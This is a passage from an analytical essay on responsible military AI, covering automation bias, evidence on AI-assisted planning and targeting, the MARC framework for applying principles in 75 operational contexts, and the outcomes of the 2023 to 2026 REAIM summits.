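Overall, 68 per cent of the studies in the sample focused on opportunities. In social science journals 59 per cent focused on risks, but in formal science journals, which mostly publish models and algorithms, only 8 per cent did. None of the quantitative military studies focused on risks. Meerveld and Lindelauf reasonably infer that the people who worry about military algorithms seldom reach the people who build them, and they call for joint research.

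Meerveld and Lindelauf also suggest that policymakers who rely on social science may be too pessimistic. Their article counts cannot establish this, because they did not study what policymakers read, and a majority of articles on risk is misleading only if the risks are smaller than the articles claim. They also left out conference papers, expecting most to reappear in journals, but computer scientists publish much of their work only at conferences. Some of the technical research on risk that they found missing may be in those papers.

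The military articles on opportunities mostly concerned tactics, while those on risks mostly concerned strategy. Campaign planning, which lies between the two, received the least attention. Meerveld and Lindelauf fear that armed forces will overlook useful strategic applications as a result. They write that decision-makers have a moral obligation to use data science if it can reduce the chance of a strategic failure. This claim is stronger than the one in the 2023 paper, but it is conditional, and they support the condition with a general work on data science from 2013 instead of military results.

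### Trust and explanation

Whether AI improves a decision depends partly on what its users know about it. Meerveld and colleagues want leaders to know how developers designed a system, what its outputs are based on, which tasks suit automation and how to deal with technical errors. They also give two reasons why a system that learns from data is never free of bias. It has to make assumptions about new cases, because examples alone do not determine how to treat them. It also learns from past human decisions. If planners always started from the same list of battle positions, a program trained on their choices would learn to favour that list.

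Meerveld and colleagues see a benefit in finding such a bias, because it can reveal how people performed in the past. That would require more than a record of decisions, since the record shows which positions planners chose but not whether the ones they passed over would have been better.

Explainability, the degree to which a user can learn why a system gave an output, can be worth some loss of accuracy. Suppose a complex model produces 90 good plans out of 100 but gives no reasons, and the staff catch only one of its ten errors, so nine bad plans get through. A simpler model produces 85 good plans, but the staff can follow its reasoning and catch ten of the 15 errors, so only five get through. The advantage disappears if there is no time to check, as with an incoming missile, or if the explanation only makes users more confident. The helicopter route would suit a simple model, since a pilot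 who doubts the risk on one leg can change the number and run the calculation again. The neural networks that Lindelauf, Monsuur and Voskuijl suggest for recognising targets have no such number for a user to correct.

Meerveld and colleagues would leave people the tasks they do better than machines, typically the most complex ones. This division of work will change as the software improves. French and Lindsay (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*, argue instead that people should make the decisions because somebody has to be responsible for them. On their view, even a machine that planned better than any officer should only advise.

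### Automation bias

French and Lindsay's main practical worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. Meerveld and colleagues discuss anchoring, groupthink and confirmation bias, but not automation bias. The omission is awkward for their argument because using a machine brings out this human weakness. Aviators can anchor on a computer's list of battle positions as easily as on a colleague's.

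The evidence comes largely from flight simulators. In a study by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues, people without a computer aid noticed 97 per cent of the problems, while people with an aid noticed only 59 per cent of the same problems when the aid failed to signal them. In a small NASA study, an electronic checklist recommended shutting down one engine although the instruments showed more damage to the other. Three quarters of the crews with the electronic checklist followed the recommendation, while only a quarter of the crews with a paper checklist shut down the same engine.

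Skitka's 59 per cent covers only the problems the aid missed, so the figures do not mean that people are always better off without an aid. If users notice everything the aid flags, and 97 per cent is the normal rate without it, the aid has to catch about 93 per cent of all problems before its users do better overall. A good aid could reach that level, but one that catches most problems and still falls short would leave people worse off than having no aid.

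Meerveld and Lindelauf answer such concerns in the 2024 review by arguing that cognitive biases and unclear responsibility affect human decisions too. That is true of bias in general, but automation bias arises only when people use automated systems. French and Lindsay also fear that officers who rarely make hard decisions will lose the ability to notice when a machine makes an unethical one. They still want AI to generate options and challenge assumptions, which is close to what Lindelauf and his co-authors proposed for helicopter crews.

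### Does decision support reduce harm?

The argument for a duty to use AI depends on the premise that AI reduces harm in practice. Meerveld and colleagues give examples of what AI could do but no measurements of its effects. The strongest recent evidence concerns the quality of plans. In DASH 3, which the US Air Force held in autumn 2025, people typically took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, 48 per cent of which were viable and tactically valid. The best software produced its plans in under a minute, and 97 per cent were valid, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that at least one of the programs made fewer errors than the human planners.

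These results support the claim that software can overcome limits of time and attention. They also weaken the assumption that complex planning must be done by people. But they compare the best program with typical human performance, and a valid plan is not necessarily a less harmful one. A tactically sound plan can still direct a missile at the wrong building if the intelligence is wrong.

Better plans could even increase harm if they encourage an army to fight more. Schwarz, who teaches at Queen Mary University of London, told Computer Weekly that war is a social and political problem, not an engineering one. She argued that more than a decade of drone strikes suggests precise weapons do not necessarily reduce civilian casualties, because they make it easier to resort to force. If each strike harmed 30 per cent fewer civilians but the number of strikes rose by half, total harm would rise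 by 5 per cent. Planning software that lets a staff prepare more attacks could have the same effect. Schwarz was not replying to the 2023 paper, but her objection applies to it because Meerveld and colleagues consider how well a military decides, not how often it chooses to attack.

The American strikes on Iran in 2026 made the question of speed urgent. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the US military hit more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, using Palantir's Maven Smart System to combine radar signals, imagery and intercepted communications. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the nonprofit AI Now Institute, called speed "a cover for indiscriminate targeting", given how inaccurate the models are. She also warned that militaries could use AI to avoid accountability for mistakes.

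The matter depends on how long officers actually spent on each target and how often they rejected a recommendation. The number of targets, about 340 a day, does not settle it, because some 43 analysts working eight-hour shifts could give each one an hour's attention. According to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026), it was unclear exactly how the military was using Maven. ABC 17 News reported that Democrats in Congress were asking whether AI was partly to blame for a strike on an elementary school that, according to Iranian state media, killed at least 168 children. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth answered that humans make the decisions, but given automation bias, the software could still have contributed.

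In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) object to arguments that treat military AI as a single thing. Their examples range from GAMECHANGER, an American program that searches defence policies, to Lavender, an Israeli system that ranks people by the likelihood that they pose a threat and flags the highest-ranked for possible attack. They class GAMECHANGER as a tool for military bureaucracy and Lavender as decision support, and argue that the two categories raise distinct problems. A mistake by GAMECHANGER may mislead an official about a rule, while a mistake by Lavender may lead to the killing of an innocent person. They name the 2023 paper as an exception to the vague usage they criticise, presumably because it goes through particular tasks. Its conclusion is still about AI in general, though, and evidence that a text summariser saves time would not show that it is irresponsible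 to do without a system that nominates targets.

CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* recommends that military units appoint officers to record flaws in AI systems and mistakes by their users. Such records would show how often a tool misleads people. To find out whether the tool prevents harm, researchers would have to give the same problems to staffs with and without it, including some problems that the tool gets wrong.

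## The REAIM summits and rules for particular operations, 2023 to 2026

The Dutch government held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023, the same week that the paper on the irresponsibility of not using AI appeared. According to the Government of the Netherlands, South Korea co-hosted it and some 2,000 delegates came from governments, companies, universities and civil society. The participating countries agreed a joint Call to Action that stressed the need to put responsible use higher on the political agenda. Kajsa Ollongren, the Dutch defence minister, said that AI allows faster and better-informed decisions, which protect troops and can limit casualties. Meerveld, Lindelauf and their co-authors made a similar argument, though Ollongren said the gains depended on the right frameworks and legislation.

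Lindelauf was responsible for a workshop on responsible military AI at the summit, according to HCSS. On another panel, the AI researcher Stuart Russell asked whether states will use military AI responsibly, and said that if they won't, they need to think about binding international rules. Opinio Juris' *'Responsible AI' in the Military Domain* (2023) argues that the evidence suggests they will not, at least in the near future. Lindelauf and his co-authors have worked instead on what a general principle requires of the people running a particular operation.

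### Adviser to the commission

The Dutch government also launched GC REAIM, the global commission on responsible military AI, at the summit. HCSS acts as its secretariat. Lindelauf became one of the commission's expert advisers and still had that role in May 2026, according to a biography for Defence Tech Day, an event in Eindhoven.

The commission's September 2025 report, GC REAIM (2025), lists Lindelauf in an expert advisory group, separately from the chair and the commissioners, so its recommendations are not evidence of Lindelauf's own views. One recommendation, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), an analysis from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, is a legally binding agreement to keep decisions to use nuclear weapons under human control. In 2020 Lindelauf expected software to help rank nuclear targets. A state could use software this way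 and still comply with such an agreement, since ranking a target does not authorise an attack on it.

The commission, in turn, is not responsible for what its advisers publish. The British foreign ministry funded a series of policy notes by the commission's experts, who each chose their own subject. The notes carry a disclaimer that they do not represent the views of the commission as a whole. The note by Lindelauf and Herwin Meerveld, an air force officer who coordinates the DSCE, represents only their own views.

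### Seventy-five contexts

NATO's principles of responsible use include lawfulness, accountability, explainability and bias mitigation. An officer can agree with all of them and still not know whether to use a particular program in a given situation. *Operationalising responsible AI in the military domain* (2025), which Lindelauf wrote with Meerveld, Peperkamp and Šafář Postma, calls this problem normative uncertainty and proposes the Military AI Responsibility Contextualisation (MARC) framework to reduce it. Meerveld and Lindelauf had already presented the framework, with examples, in their May 2025 policy note *Context is Everything*.

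The framework describes an operation by its domain, its type and the phase of conflict.

| Domain | Type of operation | Phase of conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Offensive kinetic | Peace |
| Sea | Offensive non-kinetic | Grey zone |
| Air | Defensive kinetic | High-intensity warfare |
| Space | Defensive non-kinetic | |
| Cyberspace | Service and support | |

Kinetic operations use physical force. The grey zone covers hostile acts that fall short of open war, such as sabotage or disinformation. Choosing one entry from each column gives 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 contexts.

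The helicopter planning software that Lindelauf helped design in 2022 could fall into several of these contexts. If it plans an attack on a tank column in wartime, the context is air, offensive kinetic and high-intensity warfare. If it plans food deliveries after a flood, the context is air, service and support, and peace. The software may be identical, but users planning the attack must consider whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, while those planning the deliveries mostly have to worry about flying safely.

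Meerveld and Lindelauf call their approach non-deterministic, meaning that placing an operation in a context does not settle whether a given use of AI is responsible. People still have to work out what each principle requires in that context, and they can record their answers in the framework.

### Transparency under water and in space

Meerveld and Lindelauf compare an autonomous underwater vehicle with software that keeps satellites from colliding to show how one principle can change. The underwater vehicle gets poor data because currents, salinity and the noise of ships and marine animals obscure what its sensors pick up. It can only estimate how likely an object is to be a mine, and it may have to react at once. A mistake could kill people or escalate a conflict, so its operators need to see how certain the software's estimates are, and the vehicle needs a safe fallback.

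Satellites follow much more predictable paths, although debris and sensor limits add some uncertainty. A possible collision usually develops over hours or days, so operators can trace and review the calculation before they move the satellite, and audit the decision afterwards. An error may create debris that threatens other countries' satellites, so more organisations have an interest in checking the model.

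A display that suits satellite operators would be of little use under water, because the vehicle might hit a mine before anybody could trace the software's calculation. A confidence level helps only if it is accurate. Of 100 objects that the software marks as 30 per cent likely to be mines, about 30 should turn out to be mines. A navy can check this in familiar waters, but a new type of mine could make the figure wrong when the crew most depends on it.

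The comparison supports the claim that one standard of transparency will not fit every operation, but it gives weaker support to the framework's choice of dimensions. The requirements differ because of the quality of the data, the time available and how serious a mistake would be, none of which is a dimension. An expert can take days to review the results from a vehicle mapping the seabed in peacetime, but there might be very little time when a satellite is under attack. The type of operation and the phase of conflict account for some of these differences, but a staff that considered only the domain could choose the wrong standard.

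### A software agent guarding a power grid

The most developed example in the policy note is an autonomous cyber agent, a program that monitors a network and acts against intruders by itself. Prototypes in a competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, had already found and patched software vulnerabilities without human help. Meerveld and Lindelauf imagine such an agent protecting a smart electrical grid in a defensive, non-kinetic cyberspace operation in the grey zone.

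Meerveld and Lindelauf write that ethical and legal standards demand full human control of weapons in high-intensity combat. They do not apply the same rule to the agent, because people cannot directly oversee every action in a cyber operation. If the agent can isolate an infected computer in one second but an operator needs two minutes to approve it, waiting for approval gives the intruder almost two more minutes to spread through the network. Accountability therefore shifts from approving each action to overseeing how the agent is built and its limits. The people in charge have to know what triggers it, how it chooses a response and what it may not do. They also need to test it thoroughly and be able to trace its actions later.

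Meerveld and Lindelauf do not list specific limits, but for a power grid they might look like this:

| Action | Possible limit |
|---|---|
| Block a suspicious login | The agent acts alone and records its reason |
| Isolate an office computer | The agent acts alone and alerts an operator |
| Disconnect equipment that supplies a hospital | An operator must approve |
| Disable the attacker's server abroad | Prohibited |

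The principle of proportionality here means stopping the intruder without cutting off civilians' electricity, violating another state's sovereignty or escalating the dispute. Transparency includes working with the civilian agencies responsible for the grid, since the armed forces would be acting inside a civilian service in peacetime.

Suppose the agent isolates a machine that it has classified as an office computer, but the machine also controls a substation, and a town loses power. Given that classification, the agent stayed within its limits. The engineers may blame the grid company's equipment inventory, the company may blame whoever approved the limits, and the officer on duty had no decision to make. Oversight of design can work only if somebody has accepted responsibility for each of these steps beforehand, and Meerveld and Lindelauf do not specify who should.

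HCSS (2026) describes a workshop on this question, held the day before the 2026 summit. There, HCSS and the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, examined how to apply a common management tool to each stage of a military AI system's life. The tool is a table that records who does each task, who answers for it, and who must be consulted or informed. For the grid, engineers might draw up the limits, a named commander might answer for those limits, and both might have to consult lawyers and the grid company. Such a table would make it harder for people to blame each other, but the commander would still need training to judge the engineers' work.

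Meerveld and Lindelauf also discuss swarms of small, cheap drones that scout cities for soldiers or rescue workers. One operator cannot steer dozens of drones, but removing people from the decisions raises legal and ethical problems and erodes operators' skills. Meaningful human control would therefore require the swarm's autonomy to vary with the situation, an approach researchers have hardly explored for swarms. An enemy can also jam satellite navigation, and the drones have to combine incomplete and contradictory data.

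A third example covers only the detection of deepfakes. Governments need to spot false videos early, because people who have seen a claim repeatedly tend to go on believing it after a correction. In Lindelauf's 2022 story about a terrorist group, the intelligence service commissioned a deepfake to set the group's members against each other. The framework has a category for such operations, offensive non-kinetic, and applying the principles to one would have tested them harder than applying them to detection.

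### Recording incidents and talking to stakeholders

Meerveld and Lindelauf make two policy proposals that would add content to the framework. They want armed forces to keep a database of AI incidents, like those used in aviation and cybersecurity. It would separate small failures, such as a minor sensor error, from grave ones, such as an autonomous weapon misfiring. Reporting would be mandatory and would use standard categories. Meerveld and Lindelauf cite the EU's AI Act as a model for the reporting duty, but the act exempts systems used only for military purposes, so defence ministries would have to impose the duty on themselves.

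Sorting the incidents by MARC context would show where the guidance had failed. If cyber agents repeatedly isolated the wrong machines in grey-zone operations, for example, the people who maintain the guidance for that context could require an operator's approval for more actions. Trainers could also turn the incidents into exercises.

The database would need many incidents before it could guide all the contexts. With 150, the average would be two per context, and many contexts would probably have none. The armed forces would also need to record how often they used the software, because an incident count alone is a poor measure of risk. Units may hide mistakes that could embarrass them, and secrecy will limit what allies share. Automation bias may lead an officer to approve a bad recommendation without checking it, and the unit may then record a human error without mentioning the software.

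The other proposal is guidance ethics, a method of structured dialogue that Peter-Paul Verbeek and D. Tijink published in 2020. Military operators, planners, engineers, ethicists, lawyers and policymakers place a case in a MARC context, discuss its effects and the values at stake, and agree on possible courses of action. Meerveld and Lindelauf give the example of intelligence satellites in peacetime, where participants might look for ways to gather better information without encouraging states to put weapons in space. The results would go into an online MARC repository, and participants in later dialogues would revise them.

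The dialogue can provide guidance for a context before anyone has used the system, and the database can be used to correct that guidance afterwards. However, Meerveld and Lindelauf's list of participants omits the people the system would affect. Residents of a city under drone surveillance may object to things that no officer or engineer has considered. A military cannot consult the population of an enemy city, but it could invite humanitarian organisations or people who have lived through similar operations.

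### Filling in the framework

The repository would make the framework useful to an officer, but building it would be a large job. Covering only the four principles named above in all 75 contexts would take 300 entries. Each would need people who know the operation, the software and the law, and somebody would have to decide which entries become binding instructions. Meerveld and Lindelauf describe who should take part in the discussions, but not who has authority to settle disagreements.

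Suppliers would have to contribute too, since an entry on traceability is of little use if a company keeps the workings of its software secret. The Netherlands already faces this issue. Lindelauf and Paul Verhagen, a technology specialist at HCSS, discussed AI on the Dutch station BNR in November 2026. In a summary of the programme in *Strategische Vragen*, De Cuijper (2026) writes that experts consider the Dutch forces a leader in adopting AI, but that European dependence on American technology remains a vulnerability. De Cuijper attributes the praise to experts in general, so it may not be Lindelauf's own assessment.

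Meerveld and Lindelauf concede that many real missions take place in both the digital and physical worlds, and that it is not always clear whether an action is offensive or defensive, kinetic or non-kinetic. They propose combining the contexts that apply, but give no method for deciding which prevails when they conflict. Suppose a cyber agent protects the computers of an air-defence battery in wartime. Isolating an infected computer is a defensive measure in cyberspace, which the agent might take alone, but it could also stop the battery from firing at an incoming missile. If the staff treats the agent as part of a weapon system, a person has to be in control. Always applying the stricter rule would bring back the delay the agent was meant to avoid.

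The framework also leaves out the kind of AI system. Wood and colleagues object to treating military AI as a single thing, and they name a 2025 publication by Meerveld and co-authors, presumably the MARC article, as another exception to this practice. Users of the framework must specify the operation, but a program that summarises reports and a program that nominates people for attack can both serve the same offensive operation on land, and would therefore share a context. Guidance strict enough for the second program would be excessive for the first. Adding the system's function as a fourth dimension would solve this, but even four functions would raise the number of contexts to 300.

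The policy note reports no trial of the framework with operators. *Samen, slimmer, sterker* (2026), a Dutch paper on AI as national infrastructure, argues that norms gain meaning only when people test and refine them in realistic applications and exercises. The paper has no named author, so its views are not necessarily Lindelauf's. It also describes the DSCE's contribution to REAIM and mentions STEADFAST, a consortium that combines technical development with legal and ethical reflection, training and operational testing. A setting like that would suit a trial of MARC.

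Researchers could give ten staffs the same description of an operation and ask each to place it in one of MARC's contexts and write rules for the software. If the staffs chose different contexts, the categories would be too vague. If they chose the same context but wrote contradictory rules, the framework would have classified the operation without reducing uncertainty about the rules. Ten other staffs could write rules using only NATO's principles, to test whether MARC improves on them.

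### Flexible principles and firm limits

A principle that changes with the context may also become easier to evade. In Meerveld and Lindelauf's examples, operators at sea and in space need different information, but they still need to understand the system. On the power grid, people stop approving individual actions, which reduces their direct control. Speed and the volume of decisions are good reasons for that on the grid, but a commander could give the same reasons for letting software approve targets.

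The categories could add to the pressure. A force that wanted looser rules could describe a strike on a missile launcher as defensive because the launcher might fire later. War also makes speed more valuable and delays for checks more dangerous, when mistakes can kill the most people.

Meerveld and Lindelauf let context make rules stricter as well as looser, since they demand full human control over weapons in high-intensity combat. They also write that NATO's principles, human rights and the norms of just war are relevant in all their cases, and that context shapes how these apply. This sets only a vague minimum, because they list no rules that would be the same in all 75 contexts. The ban on deliberately attacking civilians is an obvious candidate, and a requirement that a named person answer for every use of AI could be another. Writing such rules down first, and letting context change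 only how people comply with them, would answer much of the objection.

Even then, a military would classify its own operations and apply its own guidance. Russell's proposal of binding international rules addresses this weakness, which better guidance alone cannot remove. Officers would still need something like MARC to work out how to follow those rules.

### The 2026 summit

The third REAIM summit met in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Its central question, according to HCSS, was how to apply principles of responsible AI in operations, which is the problem MARC is meant to solve. Political support had meanwhile declined, according to the RSIS figures below.

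| Summit | Text | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Pathways to Action | 40 | No | No |

The count of 40 endorsing states dates from late February 2026, and HCSS puts it at more than 40. Either way, about half of the 85 attending states did not endorse the text, although it is not legally binding. RSIS attributes the loss of momentum partly to the summit's delay from 2025 and to worsening relations between the United States and both China and Europe. It rejects the explanation that the United Nations had become a rival forum, because the Netherlands and South Korea, which had led REAIM, also sponsored the UN resolutions on military AI.

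HCSS presents the summit as a success for the commission because five commissioners presented their report there and Pathways to Action refers to it. RSIS compared the two documents and found only two of the report's five core recommendations in Pathways to Action. States accepted that they should base military AI on ethical principles and international law, and that national policies should guarantee human responsibility throughout a system's life. They left out the recommendations for a binding agreement on nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts to spread knowledge.

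The nuclear omission is unsurprising, as RSIS points out, because every nuclear-armed state had voted against or abstained on a 2025 UN resolution about AI and nuclear weapons. The missing expert network may matter more for Lindelauf's proposals. A shared incident database needs somebody to collect reports, keep the categories consistent and protect secret information, and such a network could have done some of this. The Netherlands can use MARC in its national policy without waiting for other states, and could try sharing incident reports with a few NATO allies. When the summit ended, nobody had announced a fourth summit. RSIS suggests that any future meeting should focus less on another declaration and more on putting safeguards into practice.
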